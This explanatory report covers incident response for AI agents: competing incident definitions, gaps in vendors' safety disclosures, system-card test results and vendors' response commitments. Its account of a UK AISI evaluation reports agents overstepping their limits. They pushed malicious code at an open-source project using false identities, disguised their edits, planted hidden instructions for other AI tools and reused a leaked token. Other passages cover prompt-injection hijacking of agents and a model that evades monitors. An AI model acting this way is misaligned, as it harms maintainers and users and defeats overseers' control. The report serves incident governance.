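# Incident response standards for AI agents: what vendors publish, what they report, and what an incident index would need

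## What counts as an incident when an AI system can act?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools, with limited human involvement. An agent asked to compare suppliers or repair a program might search the web, run commands, edit files, send messages or place orders, choosing each step based on the result of the previous one. Because agents act on real computers and accounts, a failure can do damage before anyone has read the output. Someone then has to stop the agent, find out what happened, repair the damage and tell those affected. Security teams call this work incident response, and they have established guidance for ordinary cyberattacks. Comparable guidance for agents is new, and the bodies that collect, study or regulate AI failures still disagree about which events to call incidents.

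### The parts of an agent product

A customer who buys an agent gets a model and the software, connections and settings around it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, trace failures to each of these parts. The model is the trained network that produces text, including commands. The harness, which they call scaffolding, is code that assembles the model's input, passes its output to tools and runs checks. That input includes the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Tools are whatever the agent can operate, such as a browser, a coding environment or a bank account. Permissions determine which tools and data the agent can reach and what it may do without asking anyone.

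Different organisations often control these parts. The developer builds the model or the agent product, and the deployer uses it in its own organisation or service. The failures in the last column below are all examples from Ezell and colleagues.

| Part | Who usually controls it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer that trained it | An April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering |
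| Harness and system prompt | The developer of the agent product, which may be a different firm | A coding agent leaves a bug in place because the harness does not show it every error message |
| Tools | Often an outside provider | An order-history service limits requests, so a customer-service agent gives generic advice |
| Permissions | The deployer or the user | An agent with remote access to a user's machine changes the system until the computer is unusable |

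An account's permission to use a tool may cover uses that the task does not justify. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, gives the example of a purchasing agent that is authorized to compare offers but not to place an order. Access controls on the account may not distinguish between the two.

A chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only if a person relies on it, but an agent can do harm directly, such as by sending a message or deleting a file before anyone looks. Responders therefore often have to cut off the agent's access before they understand what it was doing.

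They also have to collect evidence from several organisations. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that warning signs can be spread across partner companies, cloud providers and the makers of downstream applications, and that no single organisation sees them all. Automated monitoring is not enough to find them. The paper cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Sometimes a firm that built neither the model nor the product holds the decisive fact. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the outside evaluation firm Irregular, reports that a fictional company name in one of the firm's test environments turned out to match a real internet domain. A developer's own logs would not readily have revealed that cause.

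One fault can also cause failures in many products. Training and system prompts stay the same from one use to the next, so a mistake in either can cause a whole class of incidents. Vendors that build on the same model may each see a few odd failures and have no reason to connect them. Even the developer can have trouble finding the common cause. OpenAI tentatively attributed the GPT-4o problem to a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

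### Three definitions

As of July 2025, there was no consensus definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The three definitions that matter most for agents differ on whether harm must have occurred and whether it matters who caused the failure.

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive of documents about AI failures, has the broadest definition of an incident. It covers alleged events in which an AI system played a part and which harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. It includes the word "alleged" because the editors do not rule on every factual claim. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors a test for whether the system played a part: would this particular harm probably have happened in much the same way without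 it?

The AIID defines near harm more narrowly than the everyday phrase "near miss", which means any event that could have caused harm but did not. The system must have helped to start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something independent of the system must have stopped it. For example, a robot qualifies if it moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, editors will usually leave the event out, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. An event in which an agent's harness blocks a dangerous command at the last moment would therefore normally fall outside the AIID's incident records, even though it is highly informative for anyone who runs the same model in a weaker harness. The AIID has a separate category, the "issue", for dangers that have not yet led to a qualifying event.

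The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm. Its definition, as quoted by Ezell and colleagues, covers an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to a listed harm. The listed harms are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to an incident is a "hazard", a class that includes both near misses and dangers that have never come close to hurting anyone. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* starts from harm and requires its type and severity to be settled before an incident can be defined. Laws mostly add narrower terms, such as "serious incident" in the EU AI Act.

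The third definition, which does not include harm, comes from three US agencies: the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance dated 16 October, introduces the "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies now write in place of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise either the explicit or implicit limits an operator has set on the task or the measures that maintain human oversight. A "control near-miss" is an event that falls short of a control incident but poses a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

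The key word is "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The agencies treat an action as instructed if the agent was following instructions that an attacker hid in a web page (prompt injection), or if someone deliberately backdoored the model. They distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. A control incident need not involve hacking, so an unauthorised payment or an unauthorised movement of machinery would count.

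| Definition | What makes an event an incident | Where a near miss goes | Harm after a prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part | Incident, if something outside the system prevented the harm | Incident |
| OECD | Actual harm of a listed kind | Hazard | Incident |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Significant uninstructed action that breaches the operator's limits, with or without harm | Control incident if a limit was breached, otherwise possibly a control near-miss | Not a control incident on that ground |

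A definition of an incident could reasonably leave out adversaries. An agent that exceeds its task unprompted suggests a problem in training, instructions or containment, while an attack calls for a search for the attacker. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a NIST workshop, McGregor (2026) also separated accidents from misuse and from attacks on AI systems, and urged people to specify which type they mean.

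But the boundary is hard to apply in practice. Responders may need days to establish whether a hidden instruction triggered the agent's behavior, so they can't classify the event until they have mostly finished investigating it. Ezell and colleagues also count poor screening of inputs as a fault of the system, even when a malicious web page supplied the trigger. The people affected lose the same data whether or not an attacker was involved. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims exposed. The control incident works as one category among several, but as a general definition of agent incidents it would miss a large and familiar group of failures.

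### The UK AI Security Institute's tests of July 2026

On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, disclosed that agents in one of its own evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had to solve a security challenge inside a cyber range, a simulated network built for such tests. AISI ran seven models on two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs it found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and the other two occurred in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

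In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the volunteers and staff who maintain the project, created several false identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Other actions included sending people harmful files and planting hidden instructions for other firms' AI coding tools to read.

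The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation live. It has found no real-world harm from the activity, though it says some actions had a limited real-world effect.

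Under the AI Incident Database's rules, this is an incident because it nearly caused harm. The code could have reached the project's users, and a person outside the system stopped it. The database lists the whole episode as a single entry, number 1633, which names AISI as a deployer. Its editors listed software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users in the field for harmed parties, which also covers those nearly harmed.

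Based on AISI's account, this case would be a hazard under the OECD's definitions, because no harm of a listed kind followed. Someone could argue that deceiving a maintainer and taking up his time already harms a community, and the definition sets no minimum severity that would settle the point. If the maintainer had been less vigilant and approved the code, and users had then lost data, the same conduct would have been an incident.

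The US agencies published their definition in October, after the tests, but it closely fits what the agents did. Nobody had told the agents to approach outsiders, and their actions went well beyond the range. AISI had not expressly forbidden them to use the internet in this way, as OpenAI also notes in its account of the tests, so they breached an implicit limit, which is enough to meet the definition. None of the three definitions depends on whether the targets were real as far as the model could tell. AISI describes this as uncertain in its technical report, in a passage that Willison quotes on his weblog.

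The planted instructions are harder to classify. If another company's coding assistant had found and obeyed them, AISI would have had a control incident. The other company's agent would have been acting on a prompt injection, which the guidance excludes if it comes from an "adversarial source", but the definition leaves unclear whether an AI agent counts as one. The question will come up again when agents leave messages for one another. In these tests, one agent publicly offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left.

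### Why 10 in 122 is not a failure rate

The ten runs in 122, about 8%, came from a test of the most the models could do, so the figure does not estimate the chance that an agent on sale will go wrong. AISI deliberately left the internet open and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity. It says the configurations it tested are not commercially available. The task was an attack exercise. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt also implied that no solution existed within the permitted scope, although agents overstepped in some runs where the intended solution was available.

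The average also hides a large difference between models. By subtraction, nine of the ten affected runs were among Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%), one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, and none were among the other five models' 44. The runs were not independent trials, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public view.

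The tests show that these models can behave this way without anyone asking them to. The rate in ordinary products may still not be negligible, because many of them also have internet access and AISI did not measure how much each test condition contributed. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

### One fault, a thousand deployments

AISI's figures allow the same events to be counted as 19 actions, 10 runs or one incident. AISI says the 19 actions "were not separate incidents", because most belonged to a single line of activity by one agent, and the AIID likewise has a single entry for them. The AIID entry is dated 26 July, but AISI puts the start a day earlier, which changes any calculation of how long disclosure took.

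Incidents are harder to count in commercial products because one fault can affect many customers. If a vendor ships a harness update that causes its coding agent to delete files outside the project folder, and a thousand customers lose work, that could count as one incident or a thousand. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems when an incident begins and ends, and whether a failure that recurs or spreads across many deployments counts once or many times.

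The AIID's working rules cover part of this problem. Several reports of one event belong to one record. A separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harms is a "variant" of the earlier incident. Editors may record a campaign as a whole and also give one of its events its own record if, as Atherton and McGregor require, that event is independently documentable and useful to look up. Under these rules the thousand deletions would probably appear as one record, plus a few more for customers whose losses someone had documented. This is sensible for an archive that people search by hand, but it makes the number of records a poor measure of how much harm occurred.

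The right count depends on its use. An engineer repairing the harness needs to know that there is one fault, while an insurer or a regulator needs to know about the thousand losses, so a vendor that reports only "one incident" tells them very little. Neither count shows whether the product is becoming safer, because a widely used agent will produce more failures than a rarely used one of the same quality. McGregor compares this with road safety, where the useful figure is harm per mile travelled, because self-driving cars can spread to more streets and still become safer per mile. For agents, the nearest equivalent would be failures per task or per hour of operation, and vendors and deployers hold the usage figures needed to calculate it.

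On the first day, nobody knows that the thousand deletions share a cause. Each customer sees one agent and one missing folder, and someone has to compare logs across organisations to find the link. It is therefore safer to record each event separately at first and link the records to a common fault once an investigation has found it. If a vendor merges the records on the first day and the diagnosis proves wrong, the details needed to separate them may no longer exist.

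## What safety documentation do agent products publish?

An engineer investigating a deleted folder will want to know whether the vendor tested for that kind of failure before release, and which safeguards should have prevented it. A vendor can publish this in a system card, a report on a system's testing, risks and safeguards, but most vendors of agent products publish very little of it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues agent products and their documentation, not incidents. The researchers read the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found no information for more than half of the safety fields.

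### How the researchers chose and read 30 agents

Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidate agents, which they found by giving research queries to language models. To qualify, an agent had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through several steps (in practice, at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions), change things in its environment and adapt to varied tasks.

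The agent also had to be significant. It qualified if it had enough public interest (10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars), if its developer was worth at least $1 billion, or if its developer was on one of several lists of leading AI firms. Finally, it had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without engineering skills. This excluded narrow coding tools such as GitHub Copilot. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was included because people can also use it for other work.

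Thirty agents met the criteria. Twelve are chat assistants with tools, five are browser agents that operate web pages or a device's screen, and 13 are enterprise platforms on which companies build agents for their own workflows. Seven of the authors filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all, on subjects ranging from its price to its emergency stop. A second annotator checked every entry.

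The researchers used only public information available by 31 December 2025 and did not test the agents. They sent each company its draft entries on 12 December and gave it about four weeks to correct them. Only 23% replied, with substantive comments on just four of the 30 agents.

An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered more systems in less depth, with 33 fields for each of 67 systems as they stood at the end of 2024. It found a formal safety policy for 13 systems (19.4%), internal safety evaluations for five and external ones for six. The 2025 edition found a safety framework for 15 of 30 agents (50%). The higher share is not good evidence of progress, because 18 of the original 67 systems came from universities and the 2025 edition's selection rules favour large companies.

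### Where the gaps are

Eight of the Index's 45 fields concern safety. They cover guardrails, sandboxing (confining the agent to a closed-off computing environment), the risks the vendor evaluated, its internal results, outside testing, capability benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents. Of the 240 safety entries for the 30 agents, 135 were empty. Safety fields make up 18% of the Index but nearly 60% of its 227 empty entries.

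| Type of agent | Agents | Empty safety fields | Agents with known incidents or security concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) | 3 |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) | 2 |
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) | 3 |

Chat agents do better largely because the category includes products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which report on safety more fully than most vendors. The order of the other two categories is less certain. A February 2026 University of Cambridge press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, put browser agents last, with 64% of their fields empty against 63% for enterprise agents. The researchers later revised the counts. There are only five browser agents, so one or two fields can change the ranking.

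Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. They found agent-specific system cards for only four. Vendors disclosed more about performance, publishing benchmark results on coding or computer use for nine agents, often without safety results alongside them.

Gaps in safety documentation matter most for agents that act with little supervision. The AI Agent Index grades autonomy from level 1, where the user directs each action, to level 5, where the user can only watch. Browser agents usually work at levels 4 and 5. According to the Index's *Further Details* page, 13 of the 30 agents reach what it calls frontier levels of autonomy, and vendors disclose agent safety evaluations for only four of those 13.

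Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others can run autonomously but have no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, a customer can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the deployment, so a company might have to shut down every agent it runs to stop one from sending bad emails.

An entry of "None found" in the Index means that the researchers found no public information, so it doesn't show that a vendor failed to test its product. They used "None" only for confirmed absence. A vendor may run tests that it never publishes, or share results privately with large customers. Few companies corrected their entries, so many of the "None found" entries rest on the researchers' search alone. The researchers read sources in English and Mandarin and found a published safety framework for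 only one of the Chinese vendors, but they caution that these vendors may document less of what they do.

The count of 135 empty safety fields also seems to include cases where no incident was found, which is not a failure to disclose. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry has information in every safety field except known incidents, where it reads "None found", yet the paper names Claude Code as the only agent with all eight fields filled. Up to 22 of the 135 fields could have been counted as empty for this reason. Excluding the known incidents field for every agent still leaves 113 of 210 fields empty, which is more than half.

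Manus, a Chinese-founded general-purpose agent, has information in only one of its eight safety fields. It is also one of the eight agents with known incidents or security concerns. If both counts are right, the only public safety information about Manus concerns an incident or a security weakness.

### Three products compared

Staufer and colleagues examined one agent of each type in more detail. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent operates websites from a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, sells Breeze Agents to automate work in a company's customer records.

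| | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety test results | Yes, in its own system card | None found | None found |
| Outside testing | Biological risk and prompt injection | None found | Penetration test, without published results |
| Compliance claims | Unclear for this product | SOC 2, GDPR, PCI | SOC 2, GDPR, HIPAA |
| User approval | Required for sensitive steps such as checkout | No approval step found | On by default, but automatically triggered agents can run without it |
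| Documented stop | Yes | Yes | No |

Comet has the least safety evidence relative to how much freedom it gives its agent. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry marks four of the eight safety fields "None found": sandboxing, internal results, outside tests and benchmarks. Perplexity describes defences against prompt injection, has published research on them and rewards people who report security flaws, but it hasn't published how well the defences work in Comet. Brave, which makes a rival browser, showed that instructions hidden in a web page could hijack Comet. Users can stop Comet at any time, but this helps only if they are watching when it goes wrong.

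HubSpot publishes more than Perplexity, though on a different subject. Its *Breeze Agents* page covers 14 agents. For each one, it provides a diagram of how data flows through the model and links the agent's security controls to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and two lists from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. HubSpot names two controls for its customer-service agent: the model provider keeps no data, and no outside company trains models on customer data.

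These promises about confidentiality are useful, but they do not help a customer judge whether the agent will send the wrong quote or act on a malicious email. The page gives no test results for either risk. Staufer and colleagues argue that Breeze's limited range of actions, mostly within HubSpot's own databases, acts as a natural sandbox. This is partly true, but HubSpot's Prospecting Agent also carries out sales outreach, so its mistakes can reach people outside the company.

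### What a compliance certificate covers

Vendors of enterprise agents tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security. Of the 30 agents, 25 had a documented compliance standard, but only five had published internal safety results. The most common standards are SOC 2, under which an outside auditor reports on a company's controls over customer data, and ISO 27001, which covers how a company manages information security. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI. Vendors often list GDPR and HIPAA alongside these standards, but both are privacy laws, and a vendor may claim to comply with them without an independent audit.

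One advantage of certificates over system cards is that someone other than the vendor does the checking. Certificates also cover controls that limit the damage an agent can do, such as restrictions on who can access which records. Weak access controls at a vendor put its customers at risk even if the agent behaves perfectly.

An agent can do harm even when every control works as intended. For example, an employee might ask an agent to send a client a project summary, and the agent might attach an internal price list. The employee was allowed to open both files and email the client, so an audit of access rights would find nothing wrong. Finding this kind of failure requires giving the agent realistic tasks and watching what it does. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a joint project of the South Korean and Singaporean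 AI safety institutes. They looked for leaks that happen when users make ordinary requests, because much earlier research had covered only deliberate attacks.

Having the model provider keep no data protects privacy, but it can also make an incident harder to investigate. The provider may have no record of what happened, so investigators would have to rely on whatever HubSpot or its customer has kept.

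### Four system cards, or two?

Staufer and colleagues give two different counts of agent-specific system cards. In their findings, they list four, for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In their case study, they say only two systems have a dedicated card: ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

The larger number appears to use a looser standard. The sample entry for Claude Code cites a section in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models that run the product. Claude Code therefore has published safety tests but no card of its own. The Gemini card covers Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model that is not among the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, although Gemini, Gemini CLI and Gemini Enterprise are. On the strictest reading, ChatGPT Agent is the only listed product with its own card. The four are better understood as cases in which a vendor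 published safety tests of a model working with tools.

### What an agent's card adds to a model's

Before releasing ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI published the *Operator System Card* (2025) for an earlier browser agent. The card names three areas of risk: harmful tasks, model mistakes and prompt injection. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) keeps these headings. Much of it covers tests that would apply to any chatbot, for hateful content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), factual errors and bias. The tests specific to agents cover what happens when the system acts.

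To test resistance to prompt injection, OpenAI measured how often the agent ignored hostile instructions it encountered while browsing. The results below are for the visual browser, which works from an image of the page.

| Attack through the visual browser | ChatGPT Agent resisted | Operator with the o3 model resisted | Operator with the 4o model resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 95% | 89% | 82% |
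| Theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Theft of data the agent would have to fetch | 67% | 75% | 58% |

A customer could not learn this from a test of chat answers. The agent was worst at resisting attacks that required it to take further steps, such as opening another account to collect private data. It also did worse than the o3 version of Operator on both kinds of data theft. The test cases were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI points out that the figures measure the model without the product's other defences. The figures therefore do not mean that a third of real attacks would succeed.

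OpenAI also tested whether the agent asks before it acts. It did so in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The figure was 100% for financial transactions and changes to document permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. To check for accidental disclosure of private data, staff ran eight risky tasks by hand, and the agent passed them all. This is weak evidence, because even if the eight tasks were a random sample, passing all of them would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31% at the 95% confidence level.

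Several of OpenAI's safeguards are built into the product rather than the model. In "watch mode", the agent pauses if the user looks away while it is working in an email or bank account. The terminal, where the agent runs commands, could make only limited requests to the internet. OpenAI describes these protections but gives no figures for how often they stop an attack.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in several settings. The model's card has sections on malicious use of Claude Code, malicious computer use, and prompt injection in coding, computer use and browser use, so a customer can compare the same model across kinds of tool. Staufer and colleagues found testing by outsiders for very few products, one of which was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

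### Do vendors test the product or the model?

Anthropic's published figures show how much this choice matters. It tested its Claude browser extension against an automated attacker that adapts its methods and gets 100 attempts in each test environment. The figures below are the share of attacks that succeeded against the model alone, the model with the safeguards from the extension's launch, and the model with improved safeguards.

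| Model | Model alone | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards made little difference, particularly for Opus 4.5. The improved ones cut successful attacks by about 80% or more for every model. Opus 4.5 was the more resistant model, but Haiku 4.5 with the improved safeguards was much safer than Opus 4.5 with the original ones, so someone who read only the model results would have chosen the less safe product.

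Even the best of these rates leaves some risk, and Anthropic says that a 1% attack success rate is still a meaningful risk. If each of 100 attacks independently had a 1.4% chance of success, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one succeeded. Real attacks are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but an agent that reads many untrusted pages gives attackers many chances.

Vendors also have good reasons to test the model alone. Customers build very different products on the same model, and results that include one product's filters would mislead customers who don't use those filters. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released in September 2026, that it ran its tests for harmful requests without system-level safeguards so that the model's own behaviour would have to meet its standard. It also tested jailbreaks without production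 safeguards.

Other parts of the Astra card cover conditions closer to the use of an agent. OpenAI scored the model's actions as well as its final answer, including in chats connected to outside services. It tested for unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and evasion of controls in realistic browsing and office environments. It also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own staff's Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is some of the best available evidence about everyday agent work, but it comes from a simulation, and tasks set inside an AI company may not resemble those of a hospital or a shop.

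Failure rates also depend on how an attack arrives. The trade publication TechRepublic reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers used the chat directly, but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content. OpenAI's figures for Astra show the same pattern, with much lower failure rates. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and 99.79% of attacks hidden in other people's content. The two tests used different attacks, so their results are only roughly comparable, but a test of the chat window alone would have missed most of the failures.

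Anthropic's 2026 cards mix the two approaches. The June card for Claude Sonnet 5 has sections on malicious use of Claude Code and on a live bug bounty that Anthropic ran across several agent settings. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compared the model in claude.ai with the same model accessed through the API without a system prompt. The claude.ai version handled harmful requests better because its system prompt contained safety instructions. Another company that builds an agent on Opus 5 does not automatically get that advantage.

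The largest developers now test much more than chat, but they mostly test a model in agent-like settings, with some checks of particular products. Their newest products do not always get a separate card. For example, OpenAI documented "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra, in an appendix to Astra's card, dated 29 September.

Companies that build agents on someone else's model have more left to document. Nearly all the agents in the Index run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a vendor can point to extensive tests by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those tests leave out the vendor's own harness, connections and permissions. An enterprise vendor cannot test every agent its customers might build, but it could test the templates it ships, with their default settings, and publish the results.

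### When the product changes and the card does not

ChatGPT Agent has the fullest documentation of the three products compared above, but it shows how quickly documentation can go out of date. OpenAI's July 2025 card covers one model, related to o3. By the end of that year, the AI Agent Index entry listed GPT-5.1 and several other models as available in the product. At launch, OpenAI had turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that attackers could not use prompt injection to extract stored information. The later Index entry describes the agent as able to access past chats and stored memories, which suggests that OpenAI had removed this protection. OpenAI now labels its launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), as outdated.

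OpenAI has updated Astra's card repeatedly. Six days after release, it expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests and added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected health-related scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, so customers who read the card on the first day saw some wrong numbers. A dated list of changes makes these corrections easy to find.

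Outsiders usually cannot check the numbers. Vendors choose the attacks, grade the results and decide what to publish. OpenAI withheld details of the prompt injection attacks its outside testers found, so as not to help future attackers. This is reasonable, but customers have to trust OpenAI's description of how serious the attacks were. Anthropic disclosed that it had used Claude Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to debug the software that evaluated the same model, a weakness that the technology news site VentureBeat highlighted. A fault that the model introduced or overlooked could affect its own score.

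Thorough documentation does not make a product safe. The Index has information on Claude Code in all eight of its safety fields, one of which records the product's use in a cyber-espionage campaign. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers ask it to. This warning makes the card more useful, because customers who rely on the monitors now know that the monitors can fail.

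After an incident, investigators need to know which model, safeguards and permissions were in use that day. If they rely on a card written for the launch, they may get this wrong unless the vendor has recorded each later change and its date.

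## What do vendors commit to do when an agent goes wrong?

Most large AI developers have published some way for outsiders to report flaws, but much less about what they will do after receiving a report. A customer whose agent deletes the wrong folder also needs the vendor to investigate and explain what happened. OpenAI has set itself deadlines for publicly reporting misbehaviour in its models, but the most complex cases have no deadline, and the deadlines don't cover notifying the customer whose agent went wrong.

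### What 11 developers have published

Many of these promises appear in frontier safety frameworks, in which developers explain how they manage the risks of their most advanced models. Twelve companies published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). New laws increasingly build these frameworks into their reporting requirements.

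Sidhu and colleagues read the public frameworks of 11 developers to see what each company says it will do after release. They recorded each practice as explicit, ambiguous or not mentioned. The ambiguous category covers high-level commitments without operational detail.

| Practice | Explicit | Ambiguous | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Bug bounties | 8 | 2 | 1 |
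| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Escalation and whistleblowing by staff | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Red teaming (simulated attacks) | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Attribution of downstream use | 2 | 0 | 9 |

About half of the developers also describe a dedicated framework for responding to and investigating incidents, but the detail varies a lot. Amazon has round-the-clock security centres and protocols for escalating AI safety incidents. Microsoft requires its product teams to collect and triage user feedback, and its response plan includes bringing in more crisis managers, forensic investigators and communications staff. Cohere and OpenAI each mention a response plan without explaining how it works. In Meta's framework, Sidhu and colleagues describe only work done before deployment.

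Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find and report flaws, are the most common practice in the table. The count of eight is approximate because the paper's written summaries differ from its table. The table counts Magic and NVIDIA as having bounties, but the summaries mention only vulnerability disclosure programmes at those companies. The summaries also mention bounties at xAI, which the table marks as ambiguous. Counting from the summaries gives seven.

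Bounty programmes, such as Anthropic's private ones for vulnerabilities in its models and its security, work best for flaws that a researcher can reproduce. A customer whose agent once emailed a price list to the wrong client may have little to submit if they cannot make it happen again. That customer needs an ordinary reporting channel, which only six of the frameworks explicitly provide.

Staff often see a problem before customers do. Anthropic employees have three channels for raising safety concerns, one of them anonymous. xAI employees can anonymously report that the company is not following its risk framework. Five of the 11 frameworks do not mention escalation or whistleblowing.

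Only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly cover attribution of downstream use, which means tracing an output back to the system that produced it. NVIDIA watermarks its models' output. A watermark could help identify a fake image, but it would not help trace an action such as deleting a file. Microsoft sells a service that monitors AI applications and agents as they run, which is closer to what someone investigating an agent incident would need.

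Sidhu and colleagues studied published documents and caution that their survey does not reflect the full scope of internal practice. A company's response team may be better or worse than its documents suggest. The frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks, so they unsurprisingly contain little about lost files, which a vendor may leave to its support desk. The survey also leaves out most companies that build agents on other firms' models, such as Perplexity and HubSpot. After an incident, their customers may need to deal with both the agent's builder and the model's developer, and the survey covers at most one of the two.

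### Response plans and reports to the authorities

A company can be well prepared to stop an incident without having promised to report it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents and recorded "No information found" for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The most recent company report it lists dates from October 2025, so these findings predate OpenAI's published deadlines by almost a year.

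The institute did find related commitments. Anthropic said it would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the second level of its safety scale. Google DeepMind said it would aim to share information with governments if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Both promises depend on a model's capabilities, so neither would apply to an agent of ordinary ability that damaged a customer's records.

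Anthropic and OpenAI also publish regular reports on misuse, which describe how criminals and state-backed groups have used their models and which accounts the companies have banned. These reports cover cases in which the user is at fault, and they don't commit either company to disclose cases in which the agent misbehaved and the user did nothing wrong.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave the most detailed response plan in its answers to the institute's survey. It said it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. It also reported having run at least one live emergency drill, and having a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. OpenAI told the institute that it could roll back models globally and restrict functions such as tool use, and that it had rolled back the GPT-4o update that made the model excessively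 flattering. If these self-reported accounts are accurate, either company could quickly stop a fault that affected thousands of customers at once, provided the fault was in something it controlled.

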